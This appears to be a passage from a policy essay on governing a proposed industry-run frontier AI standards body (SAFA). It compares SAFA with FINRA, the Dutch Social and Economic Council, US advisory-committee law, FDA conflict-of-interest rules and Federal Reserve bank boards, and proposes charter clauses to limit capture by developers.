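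That removes the functional seat but leaves the regulator dependent on industry. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, and after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised how much it had left to Boeing. An AI agency would be tempted to do the same, because most people who understand frontier models work for the firms that make them. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than any ordinary civil service job pays.

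Thomas concedes that Congress could solve this directly by letting an agency charge the industry fees and pay market salaries, but argues that in practice it has given that freedom only to self-regulatory organisations. This seems a fair reading of the past, but it is weaker evidence of how Congress would respond to a serious AI accident.

An agency is also more exposed to politics since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in Trump v. Slaughter, which lets a president remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on a non-profit board, supervised by presidential appointees, for independence. The ruling also weakens SEC supervision as a safeguard on FINRA, because a president can now remove commissioners over how they supervise it.

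### From an executive order to SAFA

Federal officials drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but it stalled because it lacked enough support within the administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised Trump against the idea. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was also sceptical. Both had commercial reasons, since Meta has published models for anyone to run, which such a body might restrict, and Nvidia sells chips to the developers that might have to slow down.

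The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The three companies were already in talks. In mid-September Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, and on 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

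On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the body its working name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies would run it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would do four main things:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
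- turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices;
- set qualifications for the auditors who check developers.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but group members doubted that it had the resources. The center's director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

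The group was also discussing who might lead SAFA. Its list included Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The group had not yet approached some of them. A well-known chair would help SAFA win trust, but it matters more who can dismiss the chair, which has not been reported.

Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan set out no enforcement powers. The White House accord followed on 29 September but gave the companies no antitrust exemption. The companies had apparently not launched the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early December 2026, so the end-of-year target looks hard to meet.

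### Three ways a standard can favour large developers

A safety standard can be sincere and still cost newcomers more than it costs the firms that wrote it.

The threshold determines which firms are members. Thomas would start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, which he says only a handful of models exceed, and let the supervisor change the figure, because members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Hassabis would use test scores. They are a better guide to danger, because a model trained with less computation can be as dangerous as one trained with more. But they are also easier to adjust to include or exclude a particular rival, and SAFA would choose its own tests.

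Established developers could gain whether the threshold is low or high. A low threshold would make start-ups bear the same kind of testing costs. A high one would exempt start-ups but leave them without the "Frontier Lab" label, which Hassabis expects to carry "significant prestige". A bank that bought only from labelled developers would exclude exempt start-ups, as if exemption were a sign of risk. According to 李, SAFA's first round of evaluations would probably not include Meta or many open-source developers, and some in the industry fear that these firms will have little part in writing standards that may later apply to them.

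The cost of testing is mostly fixed, so it takes a smaller share of revenue at a firm that earns more. Suppose a developer needs 20 engineers to run the tests, keep the records and deal with auditors. At Thomas's figure of $1 million each, they would cost $20 million a year. OpenAI disclosed annualised revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, told investors that it had reached about $240 million.

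| | OpenAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $20 billion | $240 million |
| Testing team costing $20 million | 0.1% of revenue | 8.3% of revenue |
| Levy of 0.1% of revenue instead | $20 million | $240,000 |

The same team costs Cohere a share of revenue 83 times as large as it costs the larger firm. A levy on revenue, like most of FINRA's fees, would take the same share from each firm and raise about $20 million in total. The money would pay for shared testing staff, though each firm would still need a few people of its own to work with them.

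Thomas replies that taking part costs very little compared with building a frontier model. For a developer that spends $1 billion on training, $20 million for testing adds 2%. But among newcomers, established firms have most reason to fear one that gets similar results for less money. If that newcomer trained its model for $50 million, the same testing would add 40%. This is a reason to share the cost differently, but the cheaper model should still be tested because it may be just as dangerous.

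Established firms may gain from a test that costs them money. In the earlier model of three established firms and a newcomer, suppose the newcomer's plant costs 2.5 and every firm must pay 1.6 for testing. The newcomer would lose 0.1 by entering, so it would stay out. Each established firm would then earn 4.65 after paying for testing, compared with 4 if there were no tests and the newcomer entered.

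Certifying auditors is the least obvious of the three. If SAFA certifies only a few firms, those firms can charge more and will serve their largest customers first. A small developer could then wait months for an auditor before releasing its only product. Auditors would also know that the companies paying most of their fees helped decide whether they stayed certified.

Something similar happened with credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC began to use ratings from "nationally recognised" agencies in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It approved few new agencies, others merged, and by the early 2000s only three had the status. Companies paid the agencies to rate their debt, and in the years before the 2008 crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. No AI developer has paid an auditor for an easy pass, and a strict certification scheme could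 keep out auditors who sell them. The scheme would be safer if the developers did not run it.

### Cartel or competence

Critics have reason to call the planned body a cartel in the making. Its three founders are competitors, and they would agree on what a model must do before sale, how quickly to release it and who can inspect it. Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026) reported that the body might need a law to avoid competition problems. Agreeing on release dates could raise prices, while agreeing to share test results or report hacks is unlikely to, so a good charter would keep the two kinds of agreement separate.

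Several people at Brookings, the think tank that wanted compulsory standards after the Evian summit, object to letting industry set them. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued for enforceable safety standards for every company in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), and wrote on the subject again in September 2026. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want legislation that would include civil society and raise the voices of "creators, users, and those affected by AI", none of whom were among SAFA's founders.

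In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would accept the FINRA model with changes. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the credit-rating business, and worry that FINRA's public governors can drift away from public priorities as their own interests change. They would use money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, have companies pay only for shared testing equipment, and leave the testing to institutions with a record of public service. They would also tie each company's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This is more convincing than adding independent members to a board that the companies still finance, but it needs an outside donor, and they do not name one.

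The case for self-regulation rests mainly on speed and expertise. AI models improve within months, while a federal rule often takes years. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the idea on these grounds, a year after the same newspaper published an argument for abolishing FINRA. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* adds that industry money could pay staff market wages, and that companies already influence policy through hidden lobbying. A self-regulatory organisation would replace some of that lobbying with a formal public process.

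Thomas also expects developers to police one another, because each rule burdens some firms more than others and so some member will always want it enforced. That is plausible when there are many members with different products. With only three founders, each could decide not to report the others and expect the same in return. The recovery codes also give little reason to expect that enthusiasm for enforcement would last.

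The best argument for SAFA itself is that nothing else is ready. Congress has passed no law, the executive order stalled, and voluntary tests next year would be better than compulsory ones that never arrive. Private incident reports could also help the firms fix problems before there are rules about them. But much of the case for a body like FINRA depends on its supervisor. The advantage of a formal public process requires that such a process exist, and Thomas expects firms to write good rules quickly partly because the supervisor will write them if they don't.

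### The safeguards SAFA would lack

Most of FINRA's protections come from the statute and the SEC, so SAFA cannot copy them by changing its charter.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of rules | The SEC, usually after public comment | No outside approval |
| Power to rewrite a bad rule | The SEC | Nobody outside |
| Appeal against a penalty | The SEC, then a federal court | None announced |
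| Membership | Compulsory, and open to firms that qualify | Voluntary, with terms undecided |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Undecided |
| Seats for small firms | Three | None announced |
| Rules that burden competition | Barred unless there is good reason | Only general antitrust law |

The undecided items are the easiest to fix. SAFA could reserve seats for small developers and have a majority of independent governors from its first day. A charter could also let outsiders comment on draft standards and appeal to an arbitrator. The founders could still change the charter later, and any firm that disliked a ruling could leave.

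Because SAFA would be voluntary, it could not stop a rival from releasing a model, which makes it less dangerous to competition than Portugal's factory licences. It would become much more powerful if others relied on it, for example if insurers covered only developers that meet its standards, or if federal agencies bought only from those developers. Thomas suggests using federal purchasing in this way, but only with standards that the Commerce Department's testing center has approved. If an agency adopted SAFA's standards without that check, a small developer could lose its government customers under a rule it had no vote on and could not appeal.

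Congress might also rush to make the standards compulsory after an accident, with SAFA's threshold and list of certified auditors already in place. The order was safer for brokers, because Congress put their association under SEC supervision in 1938 and did not require nearly every firm to join until 1983.

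## Limiting what seat-holders can do for themselves

SAFA's founders cannot create a public supervisor, but they could write limits on their own power into its charter. Four kinds of limit have been used elsewhere long enough to judge: independent members, rules on balance and expiry, conflict-of-interest rules, and barring seat-holders from particular votes. All four operate inside the body, and they matter most where seat-holders can do more than advise, the electorate is small and no agency approves the rules.

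### Independent members in the Netherlands

The Netherlands set up the Social and Economic Council (SER) in 1950 to advise the government on economic policy. SER says it has 36 members. Employers' organisations appoint 12, trade unions appoint 12, and the king appoints 12 independent members on the cabinet's proposal. The independent members, called Crown members, mostly work at universities and spend about four hours a week on the council, according to SER's *Frequently asked questions*. Crown members chair the council and every committee that drafts a report. They take no instructions from the government, but the cabinet chooses them partly to cover the main political movements, so they are more independent of employers and unions than of party politics.

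The Crown members decide when employers and unions vote against each other, 12 to 12, but if the two sides agree, as American steel companies and their union did in the 1930s, they hold 24 of the 36 votes and can outvote the Crown members.

Most of the council's advice on wages and prices between 1950 and 1993 made little or no difference, according to a comparison of that advice with what cabinets then did. The council nevertheless has a reputation for having steered Dutch policy after the war, with unanimous reports that left ministers little choice. In the 1950s the cabinets of Willem Drees distrusted the council and took little notice of it. Its advice counted for more in the 1960s, because the governing coalitions disagreed about economic policy and welcomed reports that could help them settle their differences, even when the council itself had split. In the 1970s a majority on the council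 helped Joop den Uyl's cabinet raise the minimum wage several times, but the council was usually too divided to offer an alternative. The first two cabinets of Ruud Lubbers, from 1982 to 1989, were cutting costs and made it clear that they could manage without the council. It may have had more influence on other subjects, since ministers had strong views on wages and prices.

Throughout that period the cabinet had to ask the council's opinion on important social and economic measures, which gave the seat-holders a way to stall. The council took 17 years to advise on who should administer social security, a question in which employers and unions had a direct interest because they helped run the system. It also dragged out its response to a request about reducing the number of people on disability benefit.

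In 1995 the government proposed to abolish nearly all duties to consult advisory bodies but keep the duty to consult the SER (Tweede Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 1995). That March the MP B. M. de Vries moved to remove this duty too, arguing in *Amendement van het lid B. M. de Vries* (1995) that this would confirm the primacy of politics, let the government act faster, and stop politicians from using the council as an air-raid shelter. Parliament agreed to remove the duty.

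SER reports that the number of requests has not fallen since 1995, but it gives no figures, and there seems to be no independent count of how often cabinets have followed its advice since then. If SER is right, the duty to ask had added little except the chance to delay. A cabinet that asks voluntarily probably wants an answer. The cabinet is also supposed to respond to each report within three months and explain any refusal, which is much like the duty to reply in France's council of 1925.

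The council prefers to judge itself by agreement, and says that more than 80% of its reports are unanimous. In an early run of 39 reports, only 16 were unanimous. Agreement takes time because employers and unions must consult their members. A report now takes about six and a half months, while the early council finished several in a few months without formal consultation of members. Unanimity is a doubtful measure of success, since the council normally writes a report on its own initiative only if it expects everyone to agree.

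Employers and unions can also bypass the Crown members by meeting in the Labour Foundation, a private body that holds talks with the cabinet every spring and autumn. The council pays 75% of the foundation's costs.

The Dutch also had bodies with more power and no independent third of members. From the 1950s, employers and workers jointly ran product boards, each covering every firm that dealt in a particular product, from the grower to the shopkeeper. The boards paid for advertising and research, wrote rules for the whole sector, carried out some European rules and charged every firm a compulsory levy. WATTAgNet's *Dutch poultry industry says goodbye to PVE* describes how poultry farmers paid according to their number of birds. The SER monitored the boards, and two-thirds of its own members came from employers' organisations and unions.

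The government first planned to limit the boards to work of public interest, such as animal health and food safety, unless the minister permitted something else, according to Staatscourant (2014), the official gazette. But in December 2011 the lower house of parliament voted to abolish them. The government told the upper house that MPs' objections were too fundamental for the system to continue, and that it had not consulted employers or unions about ending it (Eerste Kamer, 2014). Farm organisations mostly opposed abolition, but the boards closed at the start of 2015 and the economics ministry took over their public duties.

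Nothing suggests that the boards decided who could open a farm, the way Portugal's officials decided who could open a cannery. But the boards' power to charge firms that had never chosen to join was probably enough to make them unpopular. Resource's *Scrapping product boards affects DLO* estimated that abolition could cost research institutes in Wageningen about €25 million a year, or 8% of their turnover. The council survived after losing its compulsory role, whereas the boards, which had compulsory powers, were abolished. The independent members may explain some of the difference, but people also have less to object to in a body that only advises.

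A third of the votes would be too few for an AI standards body, where developers could often agree among themselves. The clause would also have to prevent them from stalling:

Independent members, whom developers have no part in choosing, hold at least half the seats and chair every committee. A standard takes effect only if most of the independent members vote for it. If the body does not give an opinion within six months of a government request, the government may act without one.

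### Balance, open meetings and expiry

The United States has relied more on procedure. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, the membership of a committee that advises the federal government must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the committee's job. The committee must usually meet in public and let outsiders submit comments. Before it starts, it must file a charter that sets out its mission and duties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that copies go to the head of the agency, the congressional committees that oversee the agency, the General Services Administration and the Library of Congress. The committee ends after two years unless the president or the responsible official renews it or Congress has set a different term.

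The evidence on how well these rules work consists of government counts and court cases, and nobody has compared similar committees with and without them. There are about 1,000 committees in any given year, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. In 2011, 469 of them were committees that no statute required, 41% fewer than in 1993, which implies about 800 that year. But President Clinton had ordered agencies in 1993 to close at least a third of such committees. The expiry rule had already been in force for two decades and had left those 800 standing, so officials seem to renew most committees routinely. An expiry date does more when someone other than the body's creator must renew it.

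The balance rule is weaker still. The official who appoints the members also decides what balance means, and the method varies from one committee to another. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California refused to rule on a complaint that trade committees lacked public health members, because it thought the words "fairly balanced" gave judges no standard to apply. In 2020 a judge in Washington held that a commission on policing broke the Act because the attorney general had filled it entirely with people from law enforcement, but the commission could still publish its report with a notice about the violation.

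Open meetings are probably the most useful part of the Act, since reporters and rivals can hear what members ask for. They require little beyond some staff time and, normally, 15 days' public notice from the agency. But the Act lets committees close a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information. Much of an AI body's work would concern unreleased models and ways to make them misbehave, so it could close many of its meetings for good reasons.

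Agencies have several ways to avoid the Act altogether:

- They can do the work in a subcommittee. Congress's definition of an advisory committee includes "any subcommittee or other subgroup", as Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* quotes it. But in the Federal Register (2001) the General Services Administration dropped an earlier rule as broader than the statute, and a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee now usually escapes the requirements. The parent is supposed to debate the advice before passing it on.
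- They can give votes only to officials. Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force consulted companies in 2001, and an appeals court held in 2005 that the Act did not apply, because no outsider had a vote or a veto. The Super Intelligence Force has the same structure, so it can meet AI developers every week without having to balance them against anyone.
- They can use an exemption. The order that created the AI Safety and Security Board in 2023 placed it under a law that allows the homeland security secretary to exempt committees from the Act.
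- They can appoint a company's employee as a "representative" of the industry. The Act still applies, but the federal conflict-of-interest rules for expert advisers do not, because everyone expects a representative to be partial.

The last of these is an honest description of a functional seat, and it means that balance must do all the work that ethics rules do for experts. An AI body's charter would need numbers in place of "fairly balanced", and it would need to apply them wherever the drafting happens:

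> Employees of AI developers hold no more than a third of the seats on the body and on every subcommittee or working group that drafts its decisions. The body publishes minutes and gives a reason for each closed meeting. It ends after three years unless the legislature votes to renew it.

### Conflict-of-interest rules on drug committees

A numerical limit on developers' employees would not cover a professor whom a developer pays as a consultant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with this problem for decades. It asks committees of outside doctors and scientists to vote on whether a new drug is safe and effective, and many of the best specialists on a disease also work for the companies that make drugs for it. The vote does not bind the agency, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues,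 2023) found that 88% of the agency's actions after 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 matched the committee's vote.

The largest study of whether these ties affect votes, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It compared the votes of members with different kinds of tie to the sponsor, the company asking for approval. The results are odds ratios. The odds of a favourable vote are the chance of one divided by the chance of an unfavourable vote, and an odds ratio of 1.49 means that the odds are 1.49 times as high as for a member with no ties. The last column below converts the results into percentages, assuming that a member with no ties votes for the sponsor half the time.

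| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| The sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| The sponsor and its competitors | 1.16, too small to tell from no effect | 54% |
| A place on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

So the worrying members were those who worked for only one company. A doctor who consults for several competing firms has no special reason to favour one of them, and may just be in demand across the field. The study cannot prove that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may choose consultants who already like its drug, but letting those consultants vote would be no safer.

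These differences rarely seem to change the outcome. Suppose a committee has 12 members, each with an even chance of voting either way. If one member has a tie only to the sponsor, the expected number of favourable votes rises from 6 to 6.1. If that member sits on the sponsor's advisory board, it rises to 6.33. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, an earlier study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, looked at 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug but would not have reversed any. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported on another paper with a similar conclusion. A standards body could be much more vulnerable, since three developers on a board of nine would hold a third of the votes.

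Strict conflict-of-interest rules keep out some experts. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to reduce the number of advisory committee members with conflicts each year, then dropped the targets in 2012 after complaints that the committees were short of qualified people. Pham-Kanter warned against simply counting ties, telling Relias Media that "we will lose some good along with the bad".

But her finding about members with several ties would apply to only some of an AI body's decisions. Competitors' interests cancel out when the body decides whether to approve one company's product, because the others want it refused. When it decides how strict a test should be for all companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may want the same answer, and being paid by all three would strengthen an expert's incentive to give it.

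The rules also miss people whose organisations take the money. Drug committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who seldom receive company payments personally. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) checked these representatives at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one was active in an advocacy group that took drug company money that year. At 11%, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. These are probably underestimates, because Kanter and Mankowitz treated groups that did not publish their donors as having none. They did not test whether the representatives voted differently.

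Many of these ties did not come up at the meeting. The agency's disclosure form covers them under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the form and does not mention advocacy groups. The agency can also give members written permission to take part despite an apparent conflict. It does so at 27% of meetings and has never published the permissions.

Companies can also influence a committee from outside it. When the FDA considered a Sprout Pharmaceuticals drug for low sexual desire in women, many of those who spoke for it at the public hearing had received money from the company for travel and other expenses, or represented groups in a coalition campaigning for approval. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* points out that the agency's conflict rules apply to committee members. Rewards can also come after a vote. A 2018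 analysis in *Science* of 107 doctors who had voted on drug committees found that 40 later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had considered or from competing firms.

Payments in AI often take other forms, such as free computing power, early access to models and grants to a university laboratory. A clause modelled on the drug committees would have to include them:

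> A member may not vote on a developer's models if, in the past two years, they have received money, shares, computing power or research funding from that developer, personally or through an employer or organisation. A member with such ties to any developer may not vote on general standards. The body publishes every tie and every exception before the vote. Members may not accept anything from developers for a year after they leave.

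This would exclude many of the academics who know most about frontier models. They could still give evidence and answer the voting members' questions.

### Taking bankers out of one decision

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has used a narrower method. It has 12 regional Reserve Banks, which lend to commercial banks and examine many of them. Since 1914 each Reserve Bank has had a board of nine directors, in three classes of three:

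| Class | Who chooses them | Whom they represent | May work for a bank | Vote on the Reserve Bank's president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Member banks | Member banks | Yes | Until 2010 |
| B | Member banks | The public | No | Yes |
| C | The Board of Governors in Washington | The public | No | Yes |

Small, medium and large banks each elect one Class A and one Class B director, with one vote per bank. This stops the largest banks from filling every seat. FINRA similarly reserves board seats for small brokerages.

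The directors do not examine banks or decide on penalties, and the Board of Governors handles applications from banks whose staff or directors sit on a Reserve Bank's board. But the directors choose the Reserve Bank's president, who oversees the examiners. During the financial crisis, companies with a director on a Reserve Bank board borrowed from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred Class A directors from choosing presidents and ordered an audit.

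For *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, read the minutes of all 12 Reserve Bank boards from November 2007 to October 2010. It also interviewed directors and officials at each bank and surveyed 105 directors, of whom 91 replied. It identified at least 18 current and former directors with links to institutions that had used the emergency programmes, but found no evidence that the boards had taken part in decisions about the loans or that borrowers linked to a director got better terms.

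That is fairly good evidence about formal decisions but much weaker evidence about private conversations, which do not appear in minutes and which directors have little reason to report. The auditors did learn that the New York Reserve Bank had consulted some of its directors, as company bosses, while designing the programmes. One was the head of General Electric, a large issuer of the kind of debt one programme supported. Officials said they would have called these companies anyway, which is plausible.

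The audit also showed that regulators can waive an eligibility rule just when it matters. Stephen Friedman, the New York board's chairman, was a Class C director, who may not own shares in a bank. He was allowed to be a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs because it was then an investment bank outside the Federal Reserve's supervision. In September 2008 Goldman became a bank holding company, which made Friedman ineligible. The New York Reserve Bank asked for a waiver, partly because finding a new chairman during the crisis would have been hard. The Board of Governors granted one in January 2009, without knowing that he had meanwhile acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan. He resigned in May.

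Investors seem to think a directorship is worth having. Adams, in *Good News for Some Banks*, measured how share prices moved when companies' executives won seats between 1990 and 2009. The shares of a banker's employer rose by an average of 0.99% more than the market would predict, while those of a non-banker's employer fell by 0.57%. For a bank worth $10 billion, 0.99% is $99 million. Bankers and non-bankers joined the same boards, so prestige alone should have helped both groups' employers.

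Adams thinks the bankers mainly gained information. Minutes from New York show that Class A directors were more likely to attend when the agenda included reports on the financial sector or the economy. When bankers bought shares in their own banks, the price rose about 1.3% more if they were serving as directors at the time, as if investors believed they knew something. Banks with a director were also less likely to receive severe penalties from the Federal Reserve, although Adams calls that evidence suggestive.

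Two later studies reached different results on risk. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2019), in *Is the Fox Guarding the Henhouse?*, found that banks with links to the Federal Reserve pushed more of their risk onto the public safety net. They counted past directors and members of advisory councils as well as current directors, and nearly 30% of the banks had such a link. Cooper (2024) matched banks that had a director in 2023 with similar banks that did not, and found limited evidence of any difference in their capital or borrowing. Cooper covered only one year, after the rules had changed, so both findings could be right.

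This evidence does not show whether the 2010 law worked, because all the elections in Adams's study came before it. Any gain from information would also survive the loss of the vote on the president, since Class A directors still attend board meetings and hear the staff's reports. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its chief executive, Greg Becker, was a director of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, which supervised it. Adams's *A Directorship at a Federal Reserve Bank Is Good News for Banks* (ProMarket, 2023) adds that Becker sold many shares days before the failure. One case cannot show whether his seat made the supervisors gentler, but removing his vote on the president had not reassured the public.

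The law also left the banks some influence over the choice of president. Before 2010, banks elected six of the nine people who chose a president. They now elect three of the six, because they still elect the Class B directors, who are supposed to represent the public. According to Institutional Investor, a Class B director who had co-founded a private equity firm co-led the New York Reserve Bank's search for the president it chose in 2018. Adams found that only 32% of Class A elections and 8% of Class B elections had more than one candidate, and suggested that bankers' associations settle many nominations beforehand.

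Reserve Banks lost little expertise when the bankers lost their vote, because the bankers can still report on their markets. The stricter rules for Class C lose more, because some candidates do not want to sell their bank shares. Reserve Banks told the auditors that they also struggled to recruit people from unions and consumer groups, many of whom would have had to give up political activity. In 2010, 82 of the 108 directors were the president or chief executive of their organisation.

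A developer on an AI board would have an interest in decisions about every rival as well as about itself. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held three seats out of nine, all three would have to leave the room when the board discussed a new competitor's model, and the other six would need to be able to decide without them. They would also have to go without the papers, since the value of a Federal Reserve seat seems to lie largely in what the director learns:

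> Members who work for a developer, own shares in one or owe their seats to developers' votes take no part in choosing, paying or dismissing the body's director and testing staff. They do not vote on any particular developer's model or receive papers about it. The remaining members form a quorum. No member trades shares in AI companies while in office, and nobody may waive this clause.
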